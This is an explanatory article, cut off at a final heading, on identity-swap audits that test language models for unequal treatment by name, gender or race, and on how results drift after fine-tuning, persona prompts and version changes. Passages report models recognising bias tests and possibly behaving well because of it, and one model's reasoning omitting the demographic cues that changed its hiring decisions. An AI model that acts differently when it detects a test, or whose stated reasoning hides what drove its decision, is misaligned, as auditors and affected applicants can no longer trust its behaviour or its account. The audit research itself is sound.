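# Identity-swap audits as monitors of change in language models after fine-tuning, persona prompts and version updates

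## What an identity-swap audit measures and why its result can go out of date

An identity-swap audit tests whether a language model treats people unequally. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some firms now use them to screen job applicants. The auditor gives the model two versions of the same case, called a pair, which differ only in a sign of who the person is, such as a name, gender or nationality. The auditor then checks whether the model's answer changes.

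An auditor submits an application for an entry-level analyst job under the name Greg Baker and asks the model to answer yes or no on whether the candidate should go on to a telephone interview. The auditor then submits the same text under the name Jamal Jones. If Baker gets a yes and Jones a no, and the model always gives the same answer to the same text, only the name can account for the difference. If the answers match, the name made no difference to this application, but it could still matter for others. A very strong candidate may get a yes under any name and a very weak one a no, even if the name changes the answer for candidates in between. One pair is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole, so auditors run hundreds or thousands.

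### From employers to language models

Social scientists developed the method to study people. In an early form, the audit study, a Black and a White actor with matched backgrounds applied in person for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, objected that no two actors are alike in everything an employer might notice, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may behave accordingly. They sent fictitious résumés instead, a design called a correspondence experiment. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés, each under a distinctively White or distinctively African-American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%. The difference of 3.20 percentage points was about as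 large as the effect of eight more years of experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer up to four different résumés, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably have noticed. They randomly chose which kind of name each résumé carried, so the comparison is fair on average across the whole sample, but not within the set sent to any one employer.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to 108 large firms. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Their main estimate of the gap is 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. They sent the applications in five waves and could not reject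 the hypothesis that the gap was the same in every wave.

The human figures have also moved little over longer periods. Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, pooled 24 American experiments since 1989, in which White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than African Americans, and found no trend. At least one experiment suggests that the gap can shift quickly. Kirk and Rovira (2022), in *Do black lives matter to employers?*, ran it in Boston and Philadelphia before the murder of George Floyd and again in the six weeks after. White applicants had a 6.6-point advantage in the first period, and Black applicants had a 4.6-point advantage in the second. The evidence for the shift is thin (p = 0.075, with only 424 applications in the second period), and Black and White applicants did not apply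 for the same jobs. Still, the average in a labour market changes only when many employers who decide separately change at once, whereas a single decision by one company can change every answer a language model gives.

A model carries nothing over between separate queries, so an auditor can submit the same file twice, which Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) began with 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. Eight models then rated each version from 1 to 5. On the whole, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. If the study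 had only compared ratings of the original applications, the gaps might have arisen because the women and minority applicants were better qualified. The swap rules out that explanation because it compares each application only with altered copies of itself.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) reached the opposite result in *What's in a Name?*. They asked models for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for the person's bicycle or how likely the person was to win an election. They ran every combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times on their main model, a version of GPT-4, and collected 168,000 answers. Names associated with White men received the most favourable answers, and names associated with Black women received the least favourable.

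Both teams tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole contradiction. The difference in tasks is more likely to explain it. Gaebler and colleagues supplied a long dossier on each applicant, whereas many of the prompts Salinas and colleagues used gave the model little besides the name, and the disparities mostly disappeared once the prompt included a relevant figure such as the bicycle's market value. An audit result therefore describes how a model behaves on a particular task with a particular prompt. The models in both studies are now old, but researchers still use the method, including in fields far from hiring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies it to medical questions across six families of models.

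### The norm, the gap and the flip rate

Behind every such audit stands a norm: like cases should receive like treatment whoever the person is, unless identity is relevant to the case. (A patient's sex is relevant to the causes of abdominal pain; an analyst's is not relevant to a telephone interview.) To state it exactly, let x be everything in the case except the identity sign, let a and b be two identities, and let P(y | x, a) be the probability that the model gives answer y to case x with identity a. The norm requires that

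P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, b) for every possible answer y.

The equation compares probabilities because most models, in ordinary use, generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. If the auditor switches the randomness off, each side of the equation reduces to a single answer, and the norm requires the two answers to match.

Exact equality is too much to expect of free text, and in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave an early version of the norm that allows some difference. They had a model continue a sentence many times, scored how positive each continuation was on a scale from 0 to 1, then swapped the identity word and did the same again. They compared the two sets of scores using the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the difference between the shares of continuations scoring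 above a cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. A model passes if this distance stays below a chosen threshold. The swap need not involve a protected group. When the sentence described a friend as a baker and then as an accountant, GPT-2's distance was 0.13, and the continuations about the baker were more positive.

Huang and colleagues distinguish this norm from a broader, causal notion of fairness that considers how a person's identity shaped the data about them. If a woman had been a man, her career might have gone differently, and her résumé would differ too. An identity-swap audit keeps the résumé the same and changes only the sign of identity. It also doesn't isolate race or gender as such. Salinas and colleagues stress that a name audit measures the effect of names, which correlate with race but may suggest other things as well.

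For yes-or-no decisions, simple counts are enough. The table below gives invented results for ten different applications, each submitted under both names.

| Application | Greg Baker | Jamal Jones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 5 | no | no | 0 |
| 6 | no | no | 0 |
| 7 | no | no | 0 |
| 8 | yes | no | +1 |
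| 9 | yes | no | +1 |
| 10 | no | yes | −1 |

Applications 8, 9 and 10 are discordant pairs, meaning that their two versions receive different decisions. The gap is the signed difference in outcome between the groups, averaged over all pairs. Two of the discordant pairs favour Baker and one favours Jones, so the gap is (2 − 1)/10, or 10 percentage points in Baker's favour. This equals the difference between Baker's six yeses out of ten and Jones's five. The flip rate is the share of all pairs that are discordant, whichever name they favour, which here is 30%. In general, if A pairs out of n favour the first group and B favour the second, the gap is (A − B)/n and the flip rate is (A + B)/n.

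An auditor who repeats the test needs both the gap and the flip rate. Suppose a year later application 7 gets a no for Baker and a yes for Jones, instead of two noes, and nothing else has changed. The gap is now zero, so a report that gave only the gap would show an improvement. But the flip rate has risen to 40%, which means the name now decides more applications than before. The norm applies to every case, and an average can meet it even when many of the cases don't.

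In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 24,024 pairs of profiles to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 953 pairs only the White-named candidate got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did. The gap was therefore 2.12 percentage points, and the flip rate was 5.8%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's gap is larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points and attribute to Kline and colleagues. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate is 2.1 points, which is about the same as the model's gap.

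Randomness especially complicates the flip rate. Suppose a borderline application is approved half the time under either name. The norm holds, but if the auditor runs each version once, the two answers will differ half the time. Gao and colleagues avoided this by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Salinas and colleagues repeated every query and averaged the results. Even then, before attributing a flip to identity, an auditor has to know the noise floor, which is how much answers change when a prompt is repeated or edited in ways that should not matter.

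### Where in a model's life the audit takes place

A model's answers can change at several points between its first training and its retirement. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text and picks up common stereotypes from it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Gaebler and colleagues call this step alignment. They consider it essential for preventing overt discrimination but warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to foresee.

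The developer then releases the model, either by publishing its weights (the numbers set during training) or by keeping them private and letting customers request the model by an identifier such as gpt-4-0125-preview, one of those Gaebler and colleagues list. A release audit measures the model at this point, after post-training and before any customer has altered it, using a prompt that the auditor wrote.

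Customers often change a model after buying it. Some fine-tune it, training it further on data for one task, such as handling insurance claims. A common technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains only a small set of extra matrices, whose output is added to that of the frozen weights. Because these matrices are so small, a customer can train them cheaply and attach them to the original model or remove them.

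The deploying firm usually also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each user's message. This prompt may include a persona, which is a character or role such as a strict loan officer. The system prompt and persona do not change the model's weights, but they are part of the text the model responds to, and the release auditor did not see them.

Providers can also change a model after an audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) calls the change version drift when the identifier still refers to the same model but the provider has altered how it runs, for instance by adding safety filters or changing default settings. It calls the change product drift when the provider retires the model or replaces it with a successor. Of four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, none was both available and unchanged a year later. An organisation that runs published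 weights on its own machines avoids both kinds of drift, but its own changes can still make an audit out of date. Changes can also accumulate. If a firm attaches a LoRA add-on to a successor model and runs it under a persona, the resulting system differs in three ways from the one audited at release.

Running the same pairs again can show whether the consistency that audit found has survived, but only if the test would detect a loss of consistency. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that deletes names, pronouns and other plain signs of identity before it rates an application. A name-swap audit of this system would correctly find a gap of zero. It would find zero again after any amount of fine-tuning, even if the system had begun to mark down applicants whose work history or dialect suggested a particular group. This is plausible, because Gaebler and colleagues found that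 models could accurately infer race and gender from the real applications in their study even with the obvious signs removed. A repeated audit can also falsely suggest that the model has changed, because a small sample or a reworded prompt can move the gap when the model's treatment of people has stayed the same.

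## Choosing the cases, the identity signs and the outcomes

An auditor who plans to repeat a test has to keep the design of the first run, because the effects of later changes to the cases or wording would be hard to separate from the effects of changes in the model. Before that run, the auditor must decide which cases to include, how to signal identity, how closely the prompt should resemble real use, and what to record from the answers.

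### Cases in which identity may matter

The norm has an exception for cases where identity is relevant, so the auditor has to separate those cases from the rest before running any. A Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, but a manager choosing a software engineer must not consider ethnicity. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) start from this contrast in *DART* and train models to tell such cases apart.

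Their questions about demographic groups come from eight existing test sets. The model decides whether a correct answer would have to recognise a real difference between the groups or treat them alike, and briefly explains its decision, without answering the question itself. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, was right in 65.9% of the cases where a difference matters and only 11.3% of those that call for equal treatment. Pan and colleagues then had a stronger model write a short explanation of each correct label and fine-tuned Llama on these explanations. After this and a second round of training, accuracy on the equal-treatment cases rose to 72.6%, while accuracy on the others was almost unchanged at 65.2%. Pan and colleagues present the method as a remedy for models that ignore group differences, but on this test Llama mostly made the opposite mistake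 before the training.

A monitor that counts every difference between paired answers as an error will register this kind of learning as a fault. Suppose that 20 of an auditor's 100 pairs resemble the diocese's post, with a Catholic applicant in one version and a Muslim applicant in the other. A model that ignores religion has a flip rate of zero. If its successor handles all 100 pairs correctly, the flip rate rises to 20%, and the monitor raises a false alarm. The auditor can avoid this by keeping the 20 pairs in a separate set and counting identical answers to the two versions as errors there.

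Some cases are hard to sort, especially in medicine. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used real records from a Boston hospital to ask five models how urgently emergency patients needed care. They first excluded obstetric patients and later left another 22 cases unpaired, such as prostate and ovarian complaints, because changing the patient's gender would make no clinical sense. They kept chest pain, where DeepSeek-V3.1 produced its most lopsided result. The model rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10.

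Sex may be relevant to such cases. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) points out that extreme tiredness and nausea can signal a heart attack in many women but may not be an emergency for most men. That would be a reason to treat some women as more urgent, which is the reverse of what DeepSeek did. Still, someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which differences are legitimate before seeing the results, because an auditor who sorts the cases afterwards can explain away almost any drift. The labels also depend on place, and Pan and colleagues warn that theirs rest mainly on American law and Western norms.

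### Names, labels and other signs of identity

An auditor can state a person's identity outright, suggest it with a name, or leave the model to infer it from the way the person writes. Weeber and colleagues compared six such cues in seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families. For four of the cues, they put a name or an explicit statement of identity in the system prompt or the user's message. For the other two, they placed an earlier conversation before the question, taken from a real user or generated by a model. Each cue identified the user with one of ten groups defined by gender, race or age. The models gave about 10.5 million answers to 1,666 questions on topics such as medical symptoms, legal problems, salaries and personal quarrels.

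The answers under any two cues correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96, but much of the variation probably comes from the questions, which were the same under every cue. Differences between groups depended far more on the cue. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each cue, covering eight tasks and three attributes. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24, a real conversation history in 9, and an explicit statement in the user's message in 20. Another cue led to exactly the same differences in only 2 of the 9 conversation-history cases. On two tasks, explicit labels reversed a pattern that conversation histories had often produced between Black and White users.

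These cues describe the person asking for help, whereas those in a hiring audit describe a candidate, so the counts may not apply to hiring audits. A repeated hiring audit is still at risk, because an auditor who used names one year and explicit labels the next could easily mistake the change of cue for a change in the model. Weeber and colleagues recommend using several cues, and an auditor who does so should report each as a separate series.

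Explicit labels may also skew an audit because some of them are unusual in ordinary writing. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial adjectives into simple sentences, such as a definition of a cartoonist, and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Many models misclassified sentences about White people as negative unusually often. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects real hostility. English writers usually mention race only when a person is not White, so "a White cartoonist" is an odd phrase in the text from which models learn. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by training a model on text that labels everyone consistently, but an auditor can guard against the problem by also testing a version with no label.

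Many audits change two signs at once, which makes it hard to know which one mattered. Young and Matthews changed both the patient's first name and the stated gender in 9,346 pairs. They then ran two separate swaps on two of the models. In one, they changed the gender word and pronouns but kept the name, so a woman called Keisha became a man called Keisha. In the other, they kept the gender and replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, another name common among Black women. The ratio in the table is the number of discordant pairs in which the model rated the female version less urgent, divided by the number in which it rated the male version less urgent. A ratio of 1 means that the two numbers are equal.

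| Model | What changed | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | name only | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | name only | 18.5% | 0.82 |

In DeepSeek, the gender word alone disadvantaged women, and a matching name increased the disadvantage. In Gemini, the disadvantage appeared only when both the gender word and the name changed. Young and Matthews conclude that the same bias arises from opposite mechanisms in the two models.

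The Gemini half of that conclusion is doubtful. Young and Matthews ran Gemini's main test on one hosting service and its separate swaps on another, and they apparently compared the new answers with the original ones from the first service. A third run on the second service, which removed name and gender, also differed from the original answers in 18.0% of cases. Three quite different edits produced almost the same flip rate, which suggests that the change of service caused many of the flips. They ran DeepSeek on one service throughout, so its results are more reliable.

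Even for DeepSeek, the direction of the flips is more informative than their number. When Young and Matthews deleted name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions of each pair identical, DeepSeek still rated them differently in 11.9% of pairs, almost exactly its flip rate in the main test. But the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00.

The name-only swap replaces one name with another from the same group, so it is a placebo edit and cannot show what happens when a man's name replaces a woman's. To fully separate the effect of the name from that of the gender word, an auditor would need to test all four combinations of a male or female name with a male or female gender word.

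### How closely the prompt should resemble real use

Short, tidy prompts are easy to repeat, but a model that treats people alike under them may not do so in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with 111 real résumés from information technology, which they submitted under names that signalled a Black or White, male or female candidate. They used three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight models from the Gemma and Mistral families. A system prompt told the model to screen candidates, and the model answered yes or no on whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included an instruction against bias. They ran each condition with four versions of this instruction, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles,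 and averaged the results.

Under the plain prompt the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might supply: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the three commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. When the commercial models reasoned in writing before answering, the gap disappeared, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions against bias, and 15 under some single instructions. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about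 the same size after they removed it.

The effect did not show in the models' written reasoning. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic sign changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing the names did not solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks added a line about membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory.

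Karvonen and Marks also corrected the bias inside the four open-weight models. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They gave the model short synthetic scenarios about people of different races and computed the average activation for each group. Subtracting one average from the other, and then rescaling the result to length one, gave a direction u along which activations vary with race. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. When the model later read a résumé, they replaced every activation v with

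v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The term v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. The formula sets that position to the midpoint for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A second term of the same form does the same for gender.

The correction usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It also worked on the university résumés, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from separate scenarios that stated or implied race in other ways. This supports their view that the models were inferring race from the university. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in the smallest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so an ordinary customer of a hosted model cannot use it. A firm that uses it should test it again after any fine-tuning, which may shift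 the directions.

The study covers one occupation and two racial groups, most of its prompts lacked job descriptions, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Its results still give auditors good reason to test the full prompt a firm uses, including company text and any persona the model must adopt. Firms rewrite their prompts and careers pages, so running a fixed plain prompt alongside the current one makes it easier to tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the firm's text.

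The selective condition also shows how a realistic instruction can make a test uninformative. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every candidate when told to accept only the top 10%, so Karvonen and Marks used an older version of Claude instead. A model that rejects everyone has a gap and a flip rate of zero, whatever its biases, so the auditor needs enough borderline cases.

The form of the question may matter as well as its content. In FairFund-Bench (Lukk, 2026), a test involving charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They paired each of 12 profiles per field with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and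 Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated an applicant from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants.

The reversal did not appear in Vohra and Ravikiran's results, where none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage FairFund-Bench had found. In yes-or-no decisions the gap was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2. These small gaps do not contradict Karvonen and Marks, who also found little difference under a plain prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained no company details, and their models were newer.

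Several features of the audit itself did affect the results. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they declared a tie every time. They also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so a tie between identical files isn't evidence about race in particular. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix stronger and weaker applications and make each racial group appear equally often at every level of quality and every place in the list. The first applicant in the list gained 0.11 of a rank on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the uncertainty is too great to be sure which is larger.

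The models also detected the obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked an open question about the purpose of a request, the models described 89% of the rankings of identical applications as tests of bias or fairness, compared with 2% of the mixed rankings and none of the single applications. These results depended on the question's wording. When it offered a fairness test as one of several possible answers, the share rose to 70% for mixed rankings and was 74% for rankings with no demographic contrast. Sending the two versions of a pair in separate queries, so that the model can't compare them, therefore seems the best protection against a model that behaves well because it has detected a test.

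Vohra and Ravikiran made a design mistake when they reran only part of the hiring test to check whether rewording the instructions mattered. The schedule that matched names to applications happened to give Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. One rewording then seemed to penalize Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the penalty shrank to 0.01 when the groups were compared on the same applications. An auditor who reruns a sample of an old audit to save money can make the same mistake, and can prevent it by keeping or dropping all matched versions of an application together.

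The study's title overstates these results, since neither rewording the instructions nor collecting the answers through a software function made a measurable difference. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report larger effects in *SafetyRepro*. On every alignment benchmark they tried, the test configuration alone could reverse which of two models looked safer. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, 2026) recommends side-by-side comparison to researchers looking for hidden biases but warns practitioners not to rely on it for ambiguous real tasks. An auditor who monitors a deployed system should use the format in which that system makes its decisions and keep it the same in every run.

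### What to record from each answer

A yes-or-no decision often matters most to the applicant, but it is a coarse measure, because a model's assessment of a candidate can shift considerably before a no becomes a yes. Scores and sums of money can reveal smaller shifts. Weeber and colleagues, for instance, found that models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users who stated their age. Yes-or-no answers also have their own bias. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes it to how the question presents the options, so the auditor should keep that presentation fixed.

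In *BiAxisAudit*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) criticise benchmarks that reduce bias to a single number based on one prompt format and one label per answer. Recording several outcomes is sensible, partly because a gap can move from one outcome to another between audits. But each extra outcome adds a chance of a false positive, so the auditor should name one main outcome in advance, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

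The wording of an answer is the hardest outcome to use well. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 under eight combinations of age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, so an audit of refusals alone would have found no difference. But GPT-4 used cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps" nearly twice as often with younger men as with older women born in the United States.

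This evidence is weak. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures in each of two models, for a total of 224 tests, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about eleven results below the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and the smallest p-value among the leading results they report is 0.012. They call the findings exploratory. The study is a reason for auditors to store the full text of answers, but it does not establish that GPT-4 treats younger men differently.

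Pan and colleagues give a stronger reason to look at wording. As their model's decisions improved, its explanations often got worse, which an audit that stored only the decisions would have missed. In their example, the trained model correctly accepts the diocese's preference but justifies it by claiming that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. They found explanations more harmful than before in 435 of 1,624 test cases. The second round of training cut that number to 119, but it used the flagged test cases, so the reduction may not extend to new cases.

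Auditors need to decide how to handle refusals and unreadable answers before the test begins. Suppose a model declines to assess ten of 100 applications under one name and none under the other. If the auditor discards incomplete pairs, this difference disappears from the results. If the auditor counts refusals as rejections, they can add up to ten percentage points to the gap. Published studies use different rules. Weeber and colleagues excluded invalid answers, which were about 1% of the total. Kohankhaki and colleagues gave each unreadable answer a random label, which would create spurious flips in a paired test.

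The rule matters most when a new version of a model follows instructions better than the old one. Pan and colleagues counted unreadable answers as errors. After training, the share of Llama's answers that were unreadable fell from 26.8% to zero, and overall accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. But about 53% of the readable answers were already correct before training, so roughly half of the improvement came from answering in the required form.

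The auditor should also record how often the model gives each possible answer, because the flip rate alone can miss a large change in behavior. When Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step, its flip rate only changed from 11.7% to 11.6%. But it now placed 93% of patients in the most urgent category, and its agreement with the hospital's nurses almost disappeared.

### The record to keep

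To repeat the test a year later, the auditor needs more than the published method. The following should stay fixed between runs where possible, and the auditor should store all of it:

- The cases, with the decision on whether identity may matter in each one, the reason for that decision and its date.
- The names or other identity signs, the group that each one represents, and the schedule that matches them to cases.
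- Every rendered prompt, meaning the exact text that the model received after the software had filled in the template. This includes the system prompt, company details, any earlier conversation, and the order of candidates and answer options.
- The identifier that the auditor requested, the model string that the provider returned with each answer, the hosting service, and the date and time. The returned string can reveal that a general name now leads to a different version. For a model on the firm's own machines, the auditor should keep a copy of the weights and any LoRA add-on, and note the version of the software that runs them.
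- The sampling settings: temperature, any other limit on random choice, maximum answer length, random seed if the provider accepts one, and number of repetitions. The record should also show whether the model reasoned before answering. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off where they could, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's provider did not allow it, and they recorded the exception.
- Every raw answer in full, including refusals, failed requests and retries. With these the auditor can apply a new measure to old answers, which is impossible if only the scores survive.
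- The parsing rule, as working code, with the share of unreadable answers for each group. If another model grades the answers, its version and prompt belong here too, since a change in the grader can look like a change in the model under test.
- The analysis code, the main outcome, and the size of change that will count as drift, all settled before the second run.

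## Telling a real change from noise

An auditor who reruns the same pairs a year later will almost certainly get a slightly different gap and flip rate, even if the model hasn't changed. Before calling the difference drift, the auditor needs to measure the noise floor and test whether the gap has changed by more than chance would explain.

### The noise floor

A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round numbers throughout a model's calculation, and the sum of rounded numbers depends on the order of addition. The same model can therefore answer differently on other hardware, or when the server processes the request in a different batch.

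Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, even if the patient's gender stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA in which the patient's gender didn't matter clinically. In one copy of each question they swapped every gendered word, and in another they kept the gender and had a language model reword one sentence. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording. If the swap had no more effect than the rewording, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance 27% of the time (p = 0.27). An auditor who tested only the gender swap might have reported that gender affects about one in seven of the model's answers.

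In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the rewording changed 6.0% (p = 0.038). Gender probably had some effect of its own, but the noise floor from rewording was about four-fifths of the gender flip rate.

Yang and colleagues explain the problem in causal terms. The auditor wants to change one variable, the patient's gender, but can do so only by changing words. Replacing "he" with "she" also changes how common the words are and how they relate to the rest of the text, so the edit is a compound treatment. And because different signs of the same identity can affect the model differently, gender has no single effect. Yang and colleagues compare the identity edit with a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the gender, rather than looking for an edit precise enough to avoid these problems or showing that the effect is stable across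 many wordings.

A placebo edit has to change about as much of the text as the identity edit does. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in descriptions of patients, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, compared with 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore counted the tokens that each identity edit changed and had GPT-5.2 reword the original by the same amount, with up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, so the matching placebo only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Rewriting the whole description as a placebo would have set the noise floor too high and could have hidden a real bias.

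Yang and colleagues used this method to reanalyse MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than doctors'. The reanalysis covered four of the dataset's edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases, and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, and five measures of change gave 120 comparisons between an edit and its matched paraphrase. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all involving colorful language and the smaller model. No gender edit had a detectable effect beyond that of rewording. This doesn't establish that gender had no effect, because there were only 100 descriptions and the correction was strict. Some paraphrases may also have altered the medical meaning,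 which would raise the noise floor.

Repeating the prompt unchanged is a simpler control than paraphrasing it, but it seems to let too much noise pass as real change. Yang and colleagues ran each MedPerturb prompt ten times and found that in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. In 12 of those 14, it did not change them more than the paraphrase did. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

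### Probabilities and direction

A flip rate usually misses a fall in the probability of a yes from 0.95 to 0.85, because yes remains the most likely answer. When a model reveals the probabilities of its possible answers, the auditor can compare those directly. Yang and colleagues did so with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, the divergence is

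JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

where each sum runs over the possible answers k. It is 0 when the edit changes nothing and 1 when the two versions have no possible answer in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02.

In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the true effect, this measure reliably found moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The advantage was greatest when nearly all the answers were the same. On one MedPerturb question, the smaller Llama answered yes for 99 of 100 patients, which left almost no flips to count. Some providers, including Anthropic, do not reveal these probabilities, but an auditor can estimate them by asking each question many times, which costs more.

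Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and asked for each person's profession. They recorded the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 in both models, and chance could not plausibly explain the shift. In the larger model, though, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer.

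The effect was easy to detect because Yang and colleagues measured its direction, which flip rates and Jensen–Shannon divergence ignore. They also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, and compared 14 changes of gender, race or age with matched paraphrases. None stood out from the paraphrases on those two measures, although describing the person as Black rather than White raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Rewording may move the answers just as far but raise some and lower others, which adds flips and leaves the average almost unchanged, whereas an identity edit that usually raises them creates a gap between groups. The lack of a difference from paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that Llama treats the groups alike.

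An auditor also cannot assume that placebo effects cancel out. Yang and colleagues repeated an older test of GPT-2 Large on 50 cases about pain relief. Average refusal probabilities differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, but rewording alone shifted the average significantly in 18 of 28. An auditor should therefore calculate both the flip rate and the signed average for the placebo, and compare each with the same measure for the identity swap.

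### Neutral words and names from the same group

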